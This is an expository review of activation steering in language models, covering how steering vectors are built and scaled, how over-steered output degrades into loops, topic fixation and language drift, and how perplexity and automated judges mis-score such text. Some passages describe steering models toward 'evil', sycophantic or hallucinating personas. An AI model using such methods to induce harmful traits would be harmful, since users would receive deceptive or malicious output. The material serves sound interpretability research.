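# Repetition, topic fixation and language drift in over-steered language models

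## Steering strength and how broken output is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, software adds to its internal state a list of numbers that represents a concept or behaviour, such as the Eiffel Tower, honesty or the Hindi language. At moderate strength the text takes on the concept, but at high strength it breaks down, usually in one of a few recognisable ways. For example, the model may repeat a single word endlessly or turn every answer into an essay about the Eiffel Tower. These breakdowns limit how strongly anyone can usefully steer a model. They also let researchers see fairly directly what a model does when its internal state no longer resembles any state that ordinary text produces.

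### How a model turns text into more text

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, or punctuation marks. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to predict the next. One odd word can therefore make more odd words likely to follow.

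A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the token's activation, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the activation and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the activation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta and one of the four models in Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

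After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program either draws the next token at random according to the probabilities or picks the most likely one.

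### Adding and clamping

Steering interrupts this process at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here h is a token's activation at that layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, the number that multiplies v. Many experimenters apply the vector at every token. Others apply it only to the prompt, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes applying it only at the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model.

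Each later layer only adds to the running total, so the steering vector carries through to the end. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final activation of a steered model as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add after the intervention. R(α) may partly cancel αv, but the later layers cannot remove the αv term itself. The unembedding then converts this sum into logits.

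The vector v commonly comes from a difference of averages. Raj takes questions with two opposed answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, records the activations for both, subtracts the second from the first and averages over all the questions:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

N was 900 for sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the user believes) and 204 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The two texts do not have to form pairs. *Steering Awareness* records the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracts the average activation for 152 neutral words. In either version, the parts the two activations share should cancel, leaving a direction that represents the difference.

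The other common kind of vector comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to split each of a model's activations into many parts, of which only a few are active at once. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero, which leaves a long list of mostly zeros. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry in the list. These directions are SAE features, and ideally each corresponds to one concept that a person can name. The SAE that *CircuitSteer* uses for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has about 32,000 features. To steer with a feature, an experimenter uses its direction as v.

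An SAE feature can also be clamped. Adding pushes every token by the same amount, while clamping holds the feature at a fixed value, so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already is. If its value is 2 on one token and 9 on the next, adding 8 gives 10 and 17, while clamping at 10 gives 10 on both. Anthropic used clamping for Golden Gate Claude, its May 2024 public demonstration of a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use a similar method without an SAE. They measure how far each activation already points along the steering direction and move it to a set target only if it falls below a threshold.

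### Why α needs a yardstick

Papers often report α as a bare number, which means little outside the experiment that produced it because neither v nor h has a standard length. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the activation (3, 4) has length 5. Adding a vector of length 1 with α = 2 gives a push of length 2, which is 40% of the activation's length. At a later layer, the activation might be (30, 40), with length 50. The same push is then 4% of that length and may have no visible effect.

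The norm ratio expresses the strength in a form that travels better. It is the ratio of the added vector's length to the length of the activation that receives it:

norm ratio = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Useful values of α vary far more in practice than in the toy case. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) rescaled their steering vectors to a common length, then used α = 40 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and α = 3,500, nearly ninety times as much, on Gemma-2-27B-IT. With plain addition at every token, an automated judge counted success on 94 of 100 test prompts for Qwen and 92 of 100 for Gemma.

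Comparing models at the same raw α can therefore produce patterns that come from the unit. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models at a fixed layer with a fixed raw coefficient, and the effect rose steadily from the model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 14 billion. But one unit of raw strength displaced the activation by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size. When they set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering still worked at every size and the trend was no longer statistically significant, though their interval leaves room for a moderate real increase. Scoring the effect differently, or choosing the layer and strength better, also removed the trend, so the unit was not the only cause.

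Researchers compute the ratio in two slightly different ways. Raj divides by the average length of unsteered activations at the layer, so the vector added to each token has the same length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of each token's own activation and tries ratios from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The two methods agree for a typical token but differ for tokens with unusually long or short activations.

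*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a model that reads both images and text, gives a sense of how large a ratio of 1 is. In the three layers that it steers, activations have average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the difference between emotional and neutral inputs has a length of 33 to 59. A push with a ratio of 1 would therefore be about seven times as long as the difference that occurs in the data. The paper uses a smaller unit because it expects such a push to move the model far from its usual states and produce degenerate text. This expectation is based on the lengths and was not tested, but it explains why many experimenters treat a ratio of 1 as already extreme.

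Steering with equal norm ratios can still cause unequal damage. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes coefficients whose force grows with the layer's typical activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a model with 2 billion parameters and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, where coherence collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the extra force, but if the push grew in step with the activation, the norm ratio was about the same at both layers, and something else about the later layer, such as its closeness to the output, must have contributed. When Wu and colleagues fixed the ratio at 1 and the layer at two-thirds depth, the share of concepts that steered successfully still varied between 25% and 88% across model sizes. The ratio makes the sizes of pushes comparable, but the layer and direction still have to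 be reported with it.

### What counts as broken

Steering succeeds when the concept appears and the text still answers the prompt. For example, if a user asks for business ideas and the vector represents the Eiffel Tower, a list of workable ideas that includes a souvenir stall near the tower is a success. Over-steering begins at the strength where a further increase damages the text faster than it strengthens the intended effect. Output is degenerate if it fails as language or doesn't answer the prompt, however strongly it expresses the concept.

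Five patterns recur in broken output. In a repetition loop, the model keeps producing the same token or phrase. In topic fixation, the text stays grammatical but returns to the steered concept regardless of the prompt. In grammatical breakdown, the output is a string of words or word fragments that no longer form sentences. Language drift is an unrequested change of language or script, such as switching to Chinese partway through a reply to an English question. Finally, the model may fail to address the prompt by refusing a harmless request, stopping after a few words or answering a different question. The patterns can overlap, since a loop may well consist of the steered word, but they affect the measurements differently.

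### Counting repeats and scoring surprise

The simplest measure of looping is the share of three-token windows in a text that repeat an earlier window. An Eiffel Tower vector applied far too strongly can produce output like "E E E E E E". If each E is one token, the six tokens contain four overlapping windows, and the last three repeat the first, so the share is 3/4, or 0.75. A normal paragraph scores close to zero.

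Repetition measures can miss a jumble of unrelated words or a fluent essay on the wrong subject. A reply that stops after two tokens is too short to contain any of the token sequences they check. Long texts pose the opposite problem, because they accumulate harmless repeats. Herbster and colleagues encountered this in conversations of five and ten turns. They tracked the share of four-token sequences that had appeared in an earlier turn, and the share of sentences close in meaning to an earlier one, which catches a model that keeps rewording one point. Both shares rise as any conversation gets longer, so the researchers plotted unsteered conversations for comparison.

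Perplexity approaches the text from the other side and asks how surprising it is to a language model. For steering experiments the natural scorer is the unsteered model, which reads the finished text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. Some researchers, including Herbster and colleagues, report cross-entropy instead, which is the logarithm of perplexity and grows more evenly with steering strength.

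Perplexity can rate a repetition loop as more fluent than normal text, because a model that has just read several Es assigns a high probability to another. If each E in "E E E E E E" has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. For comparison, Saadatinia and colleagues report a median of 27.5 for unsteered text from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 100 harmless prompts. In practice, the first E would be much less predictable than the rest. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the six-token text is about 5. If the loop continues to 100 tokens, the perplexity falls to about 1.2, because the first E has less effect on the average, so longer loops get better scores.

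High perplexity is ambiguous too. Garbled text raises it, but so does a sensible list of business ideas that mentions the Eiffel Tower for no evident reason. A steering vector that works will therefore usually raise perplexity somewhat.

Saadatinia and colleagues divide the steered text's perplexity by the unsteered text's and accept only ratios between 0.01 and 1.5, reasoning that values near zero indicate repetitive or collapsed text and values above 1.5 indicate incoherence. They set the limits with the help of a judging model and then by reading outputs themselves. The lower limit is very permissive, however. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio can be under 0.01 only if the unsteered text has a perplexity above 100. With a baseline of 27.5, the six Es, whose perplexity is 1.1, have a ratio of 0.04 and pass.

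### Checking the language

Neither measure reliably detects a change of language. Fluent Spanish is no more repetitive than English, and a multilingual model assigns it fairly high probability once the first few words have established the language. Experimenters therefore run a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a passage from its characters and words, and compare the result with the language of the prompt. These programs are less reliable on short replies, and they cannot meaningfully classify a loop of single letters, which belongs to no language.

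Another approach is to measure token probabilities before the model chooses each token. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who deliberately steer Llama-3 8B toward Hindi and Spanish, use scripts and word lists to sort the vocabulary into a set of tokens for each language. Over the first three steps of a reply, they sum the probability on the target language's tokens and subtract the sum for English. A positive result means the model leans toward the target language. Script alone easily separates Hindi from English, but Spanish and English share a script, so separating them depends on the word list, and many tokens could belong to either language.

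### Judging concept and answer

To find out whether steering worked, an experimenter has to detect the target concept as well as measure how broken the text is. The simplest test is to count how often a keyword appears, but this favors repetitive output, since "Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel" contains the word more densely than any successful answer could.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods with one another and with ordinary prompting, uses another language model to judge the output. The judge gives each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether the concept is present, whether the text follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. For the concept rating, its instructions are to look for the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". By design, output that loops on the steered word can therefore get a high concept rating, and the failure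 has to show up in the other two ratings.

The benchmark combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals, or zero if any rating is zero. An unsteered answer that is otherwise perfect but leaves out the concept is rated 0, 2 and 2, which gives a harmonic mean of 0 and an ordinary average of 1.33. A steered answer that is passable in every respect is rated 1, 1 and 1, so both means are 1. The harmonic mean therefore favors the steered answer, while the ordinary average would favor no steering.

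The table below compares the measures on six invented answers to a request for business ideas, written as if the model were steered with an Eiffel Tower vector. The ratings are what a careful judge would plausibly give.

| Answer | Repeated three-token windows | Perplexity, unsteered model | Concept, instruction, fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable ideas, one of them a stall near the tower | few | somewhat raised | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
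| "Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel" and so on | nearly all | close to 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A fluent history of the tower | few | ordinary | 2, 0, 2 | 0 |
| Tower-related words in no order | few | very high | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Workable ideas with the tower, in Spanish | few | ordinary or raised | up to 2, 2, 2 | up to 2 |
| A polite refusal | few | low | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |

The harmonic mean separates success from most failures, but it gives repeated text, a lecture, jumbled text and a refusal the same score of zero. The three separate ratings are needed to tell how a model broke. The Spanish reply could still get full marks, because none of the three ratings covers the language of the reply.

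Many steering papers use multiple-choice tests to check that the model has kept its general abilities, but these tests measure the generated text even less directly. Raj's checks compare the scores the model gives to a few fixed answers, so the model writes no text in which a loop could appear. Raj therefore also tests open-ended writing, and reports that settings that pass the multiple-choice checks can still carry over unevenly to it.

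### When the judge is wrong

Automated judges also miss some failures, and they miss more when they are asked a narrower question. A classifier that looks for insults finds none in gibberish, so it records an improvement. Saadatinia and colleagues therefore asked a language model to rate toxicity and fluency together, and found that a standard difference-of-averages method reduced toxicity most only where fluency dropped sharply. Pham and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared variants of their own method. They read the replies by hand and found that the variants the automated judge scored as most successful often produced degenerate text, with tokens or phrases repeating near the end.

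The position of those repeats matters when sampling outputs, because a reader who stopped after the first lines would have agreed with the judge. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses *AxBench*'s ratings to argue that SAE steering performs better than the benchmark reported. To guard against such errors, it prints randomly picked examples beside its scores and releases every text its models generated.

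## How output changes as strength rises

The direct way to find where steering breaks a model is to hold the vector fixed, raise the strength α in small steps and score the text at each step. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) did this for a single concept, in an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with a model that anyone can download.

### The Eiffel Tower sweep

On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, Louapre found one feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that clearly responded to the Eiffel Tower. It was at layer 15, about halfway up the model, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77. The feature's direction has length 1, so α is the length of the vector added to the activation. The average activation length in this model grows roughly in step with the layer number and is about 15 at layer 15, so α = 7.5 corresponds to a norm ratio of about 0.5.

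Louapre generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 50 prompts, at strengths α from 0 to about 14. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rated the answers on *AxBench*'s three scales. Below α = 5, steering had almost no effect. The concept rating stayed at zero, and the instruction-following and fluency ratings stayed close to 2. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear in the answers while the other two ratings fell. The fall was rather sudden, at a threshold between 7 and 9, or roughly half the usual activation length.

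Above a strength of 10, the text turned to gibberish. Fluency and instruction following dropped to about zero, and the concept rating also fell. The loops were strings of "E", the first of the three tokens ("E", "iff", "el") that the model splits "Eiffel" into, so they no longer named the tower. The damage was mainly looping. The share of repeated three-token windows had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction following.

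The harmonic mean of the three ratings peaked at about 0.45, at α = 8.5. Louapre then tested that strength on 400 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens, and compared it with the same model unsteered, under a system prompt that told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency, and 27% of its three-token windows were repeats. The prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency, and its harmonic mean was 1.67, against 0.44 for the steered model.

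Even at the best strength, most of the steered answers failed completely in at least one respect, although the three averages make them look mediocre but usable. An answer with no zero among its ratings has a harmonic mean of at least 1. Since the harmonic mean averaged 0.44 over all answers, at most 44% of them avoided a zero and at least 56% received one. The output was therefore a mixture of decent answers and outright failures.

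Louapre compares the result with the 0.2 that *AxBench* reported for SAE steering, but warns that the two are not directly comparable because the models and concepts differ. *Steering LLMs?* disputes the *AxBench* figure.

### The same strength on different prompts

Outputs at the same strength vary partly because the prompts differ. Before the sweep, Louapre tried the Eiffel Tower feature by hand on Neuronpedia. Asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8, which is the intended effect, but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious trace of the tower at 8, apart perhaps from a leaning toward French food and culture, and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

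No single value of α suits both prompts. One shows no steering effect at 8, and the other's output has already broken down at 11. These trials were informal, but in the sweep, too, some prompts gave good answers while others failed completely at the same strength. A fixed α is therefore a compromise, and averaging over many prompts hides how much their usable ranges differ.

Louapre also compared these values with those used for Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed value, which would be roughly 25 to 50 for the Eiffel Tower feature, but Llama wrote gibberish almost every time above 20. Louapre could not explain the difference. Claude, the larger model, may tolerate stronger steering, but the two companies' models and SAEs also have different scales, so the same multiple does not necessarily give the same norm ratio.

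### Clamping, temperature and a repetition penalty

Louapre next replaced addition with clamping, at the same value of 8.5. The concept appeared more often, according to both the judge's ratings and a count of the word "eiffel", and the other scores did not get worse. *AxBench*, in contrast, had found that clamping worked less well than adding on Google's Gemma models.

Louapre offers two reasons why clamping might help. It prevents the feature from climbing too high when earlier mentions of the tower have already activated it, and it might counteract other features that suppress the concept when it becomes too strong. If the first reason were correct, fluency should have improved, but only the concept rating did, so Louapre leans toward the second without having tested it. Louapre suggests looking at answers in which the model reverses itself, such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually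 I'm not", and checking which features activate just before the "No".

To reduce the loops, Louapre also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 1.0 to 0.5. Louapre added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens the model has already written. Repetition fell and fluency rose, with no loss in the concept or instruction ratings. Louapre made both changes together, so their effects cannot be separated. But lower temperature usually makes loops more likely, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the improvement.

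The penalty affects only which tokens are chosen and does not reduce the excessive steering that causes the problem. *AxBench* did not use one because people do not normally run models that way. Louapre mentions, in a list of open questions, that about 20% of prompts still received at least one zero. That figure must describe one of the improved set-ups, since plain addition gave a zero on more than half of prompts.

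### Toward a trait or away from it

Adding a steering vector induces a trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait, but the two break the model at different strengths. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects to fail at everything. The researchers built each vector as a difference of averages and applied it at every token of the reply. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the trait and the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. Each persona had 200 combinations of question and system prompt, and the researchers averaged five runs.

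Coherence fell whether the vector was added or subtracted, once the steering was strong enough. It collapsed at a smaller strength and more steeply when the vector was added to induce the persona, for all six personas in both models. Izawa and colleagues' explanation is that subtracting the vector moves the model toward neutral assistant prose, which it writes anyway, while adding it moves the model toward text it rarely produces. At a given strength the vector has the same length either way, so the norm ratio alone cannot explain the difference.

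In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range in both directions.

Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of vector used. Ordinary text never gives an SAE feature a negative value, so pushing one far below zero may produce activations as unfamiliar to the model as those from pushing it far above its maximum. The negative end of a difference of averages, by contrast, points toward the activations of real neutral text.

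Some measures show the breakdown late or not at all. In Izawa and colleagues' tests, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent. Perplexity on Qwen worsened about equally in both steering directions, so it did not show the asymmetry between them. Scores on a test of following checkable instructions did decline, but at higher strengths than coherence did. If open-ended text generally breaks down before test scores fall, the usable range is at most Anthropic's −5 to 5.

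### The layer and the point of entry

The collapse in *Look Before You Steer* suggests that the breaking point also depends on the layer, even at equal norm ratios. The last layers are especially fragile.

Sweeps across layers usually record where steering works best, which may differ from where it does least harm. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 models at strengths of +1 and −1 and counted how often the models chose the answer that matched the target behaviour. The effect was largest at layer 15 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model and at layer 29 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Both layers are near or below the middle, which agrees with Louapre's choice.

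Spreading the steering over several layers made little overall difference in Louapre's experiments, which used two Eiffel Tower features and then eight, in layers 11 to 23, after a search for the best combination of strengths. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, but the concept rating fell slightly, and the harmonic mean barely changed. The features may duplicate one another, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy.

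Where the vector was added within a layer made a larger difference. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second block that processes each token separately. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in each of their two models that contributed most to all or nearly all personas, and added the vector only to the output of those heads. They compared five places to add the vector by the highest average trait score each reached while coherence stayed at 80 or more. For the humorous persona in Qwen, adding the vector to the residual stream at the end of the layer gave a score of 17.8, and adding it to the three heads gave 60.7.

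Steering the three heads worked better in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. In the other three Llama cases, which all involved inducing a harmful trait, steering the residual stream just after the attention heads worked better. The researchers suspect that steering the whole stream also amplifies content unrelated to the persona. Steering a few heads needed larger values of α, so comparing the methods at equal α would have been misleading. Comparing them at equal coherence avoids this.

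### Model size

The two findings most directly about model size appear to contradict each other. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better. They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B with vectors for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and measured the change in multiple-choice answers at strengths from −10 to 10. The intended answers became more frequent up to a strength of about +2 in the 8B model and about +6 in the 70B model. The effect then shrank as the models began to write gibberish. The largest effect was about the same in both models, and the 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched along the strength axis.

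A change of unit would also stretch the curve sideways. If one unit of α moved the 70B model's activations a third as much, relative to their length, its curve would be three times as wide with the same peak. Wu and colleagues found that the unit can create trends with model size in this way, and Hao and colleagues compare raw strengths.

Their other tests are inconclusive. On 540 questions written to resemble real use, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, the 8B model lost coherence much faster than the 70B. Steering had no clear effect on either model's behaviour on those questions, so the test shows that the larger model tolerates stronger steering, but not whether that steering is useful. On MMLU, the larger model did worse. At a strength of +2, with vectors averaged over 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by about 4% relative to its unsteered level and the 70B model's fell by about 8%.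 With vectors from a single example, the 8B model's score fell by 31% and the 70B model's by 60%.

The opposing evidence comes from a 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, for which Claude ran an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models in several sizes. Claude asked the models "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the activations at "owl" in "The caracara is an owl" minus the activations at "hawk" in the same sentence with "hawk" instead. At each strength, Claude recorded how many answers contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python questions the model got wrong. Small models had a usable range between the strength where "owl" appeared and the strength where coding failed, but the larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl".

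Two more questions, about geography and the planets, gave similar results on the three smaller models, with a narrower range for larger models. The evidence is thin because each vector came from one pair of words and there were only five coding questions, so one extra failure moves the score by 20 percentage points. The author says that planting a specific false fact may be unusually hard and that poor technique may have contributed. In the replies, a researcher who had tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters reported no clear limit with model size.

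The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the usable range of strengths has a lower end as well as an upper one. Hao and colleagues mainly measured the upper end, where the text breaks, and found it at a larger raw strength in the larger model. The forum experiment adds the lower end, where steering starts to work. For a well-known fact, the lower end seems to rise faster with model size than the upper end, so a larger model can tolerate stronger steering and still leave no room to steer. The experiment's author guesses that larger models store facts more redundantly across layers, which makes a push at one layer easier to override.

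The two studies also used different vectors. Hao and colleagues found that vectors made from few examples did the most damage, and that they hurt the larger model more, so a vector made from a single pair of words should do the most damage to a large model. The two studies cannot support a general rule that model size makes steering easier or harder.

### How sudden the collapse is

In the examples that Izawa and colleagues print, the shape of the decline depends on the trait, whereas Louapre describes a threshold. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen at five strengths, with a system prompt that already asked for the persona. The table gives the judge's scores for two of the replies, one to a question about recycling and one to a question about a missed deadline.

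| Strength | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The humorous reply collapsed within one and a half units. At 2.5 it was mostly the word "like", and even the humour score had dropped, much as the Eiffel Tower disappeared from Louapre's gibberish. The "loser" reply declined slowly and remained readable, though rambling, at every strength. A passionate reply still had a coherence of about 85 at a strength of 1.5, but this fell to 18.8 at 2.5. The researchers picked these single replies to illustrate the collapse, so they show that both gradual and sudden declines occur but not how common each is.

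Averaging over many prompts can also make sudden breakdowns look gradual, because each prompt may break down at a different strength. Coarse steps between strengths can make a gradual decline look sudden. Anthropic's nine strengths between −20 and 20 are about five units apart, so a decline that starts anywhere between 5 and 10 would look like a sharp break at 5.

The judge's scoring also limits what a sweep can show. With three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, the harmonic mean of a single answer can take only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. A gradual decline in an answer's quality can therefore appear as a sudden drop in its score. Suppose that 40% of answers score 1.1 and the rest score 0, which gives Louapre's average of 0.44. The standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread, is then about 0.54. By the formula Louapre uses for significance, the average scores for two strengths tested on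 50 prompts each would have to differ by about 0.2 to be significant, which is nearly half the height of the peak. The sweep can therefore show that 8.5 beats both 3 and 13, but it cannot separate 8.5 from 8 or 9. The gap of 1.23 between steering and prompting, on 400 prompts each, is far too large to be noise.

More prompts would not remove the judge's biases. Louapre found the concept ratings harsh and literal, since the judge sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure. A scale from 0 to 100 gives finer ratings, but people still have to confirm them. In Izawa and colleagues' study, three human raters agreed with the judge on 91.7% of coherence comparisons. Each comparison paired a reply that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, so the check did not cover the middle of the scale, where a gradual decline would show up.

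## What strong steering does to next-token probabilities

Sweeps score finished text, so they show when a model breaks but not how its next-token predictions changed. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, derives how each token's probability changes as α grows. The researchers prove most of their results for a model far simpler than a chatbot, and one for real transformers, the layered networks behind nearly all current chatbots. They then test the predictions on eleven language models.

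### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no layers. It stores a separate list of numbers, h, for each context (a text whose next token it has to predict) and multiplies h by the unembedding matrix W to get the logits. Training can set each h to any value. The researchers argue that a large network is flexible enough to produce whatever predictions fit its training data, so the way it computes h matters less.

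In the training data, the vocabulary divides into concepts that share no tokens, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, and each context draws its tokens from a single concept, as "aab" and "ABB" do. A token has one probability after any context from its own concept and a lower one after any other context. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The researchers also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities match those in the data. Training on a small invented data set came close to this, with a cross-entropy of 1.3318 against a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317.

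The steering vector v is a difference of averages between contexts from the target concept and an equal number of others. Because the model only multiplies h by W, adding αv to h changes each token's logit by α times a fixed number. That number is the token's average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average log-probability after the others, plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. The paper's name for it is the log-odds, M(z), of a token z. In plainer terms it is the token's gain per unit of α. The steered probability then has an exact formula:

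p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α·M(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(α·M(z′))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor specific to that token, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Under the paper's assumptions, every token in the target concept has a positive gain, and every other token has a gain of zero or less.

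### Rise, peak and fall

Suppose that a model steered toward joy has to complete "Today the weather is" and can choose from only three tokens. In this invented example, "joyful" starts with a logit of −2, "lovely" with 0 and "cloudy" with 3. Their gains are 1, 0.8 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

| α | joyful | lovely | cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
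| 6.4 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The vector favours "lovely" at every strength, yet its probability peaks near α = 6.4 and then falls, because "joyful" gains faster. The slope of each curve explains the timing:

change in p(z) per unit of α = p(z) · (M(z) − average gain)

The average gain weights each token's gain by its current probability. With no steering, "cloudy" has nearly all the probability and the average is 0.04, so "lovely", whose gain is 0.8, rises quickly as steering increases. As probability moves to tokens with high gains, the average climbs, and at α = 6.4 it reaches 0.8. At higher α, "lovely" is below average and loses probability. The average can approach 1 but never pass it, so "joyful", whose gain is 1, never loses probability.

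The same argument covers a vocabulary of any size. The average gain rises with α because its rate of change equals the variance of the gains, which is positive unless all the gains are equal. Each token's probability therefore rises until the average reaches that token's gain, and falls from then on. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest gain, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities fall from the start. Tokens outside the target concept have lower gains than tokens inside it, so their probabilities peak at a smaller α.

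The position of a peak also depends on the prompt. If "cloudy" starts with a logit of 6 because the prompt favors it more strongly, "lovely" peaks at α = 9.4 with a probability of 0.47. At α = 6.4, the best strength for the first prompt, "cloudy" still has a probability of 0.62. Such a difference could explain why steering with the Eiffel Tower feature at the same strength changed the answer to one of Louapre's prompts but had no visible effect on another. The researchers conclude from this that α should adapt to each prompt.

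### What happens to other concepts

Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens in a concept gives the concept's probability, which the researchers show is an S-shaped function of a running total:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + ν(α))))

Here r is the concept's starting log-odds. ν(α) starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the average gain inside the concept minus the average gain outside it. For the target concept, that difference is always positive, so its probability keeps rising as α increases. If every token in a concept has a lower gain than every token outside it, the concept's probability keeps falling.

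The paper's description of the concepts in between doesn't match its formula. The researchers write that the probability of such a concept returns to its unsteered value at large α, but in their theorem the change tends to minus the unsteered probability, so the probability falls to zero, as it also does in the proof. In February 2026 slides on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Garreau describes the curve for these concepts as a bump, which fits the formula.

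The three alphabets show how such a bump arises. Suppose each letter has a probability of 0.3 after contexts of its own kind and 1/60 after any other, and the vector points from upper case to lower case. The gains are about 2.9 for lower-case letters, 0 for Greek ones and −2.9 for upper-case ones. After an upper-case context, the total probability of Greek letters is 5% without steering, 10.5% at α = 0.5, 5% again at α = 1 and 0.3% at α = 2. The vector doesn't change the Greek logits, but Greek letters gain probability at first because the upper-case letters lose it, and then the lower-case letters take most of it.

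In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered the activation that feeds directly into Gemma-3-4B's unembedding, so each logit changes in proportion to the steering strength, as in the simplified model. The text was "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", which calls for a verb such as "maintain" or "operate", and the vector pointed toward third-person forms such as "maintains". At intermediate strengths, a good deal of the probability went to "to", which is neither a base-form verb nor a third-person one.

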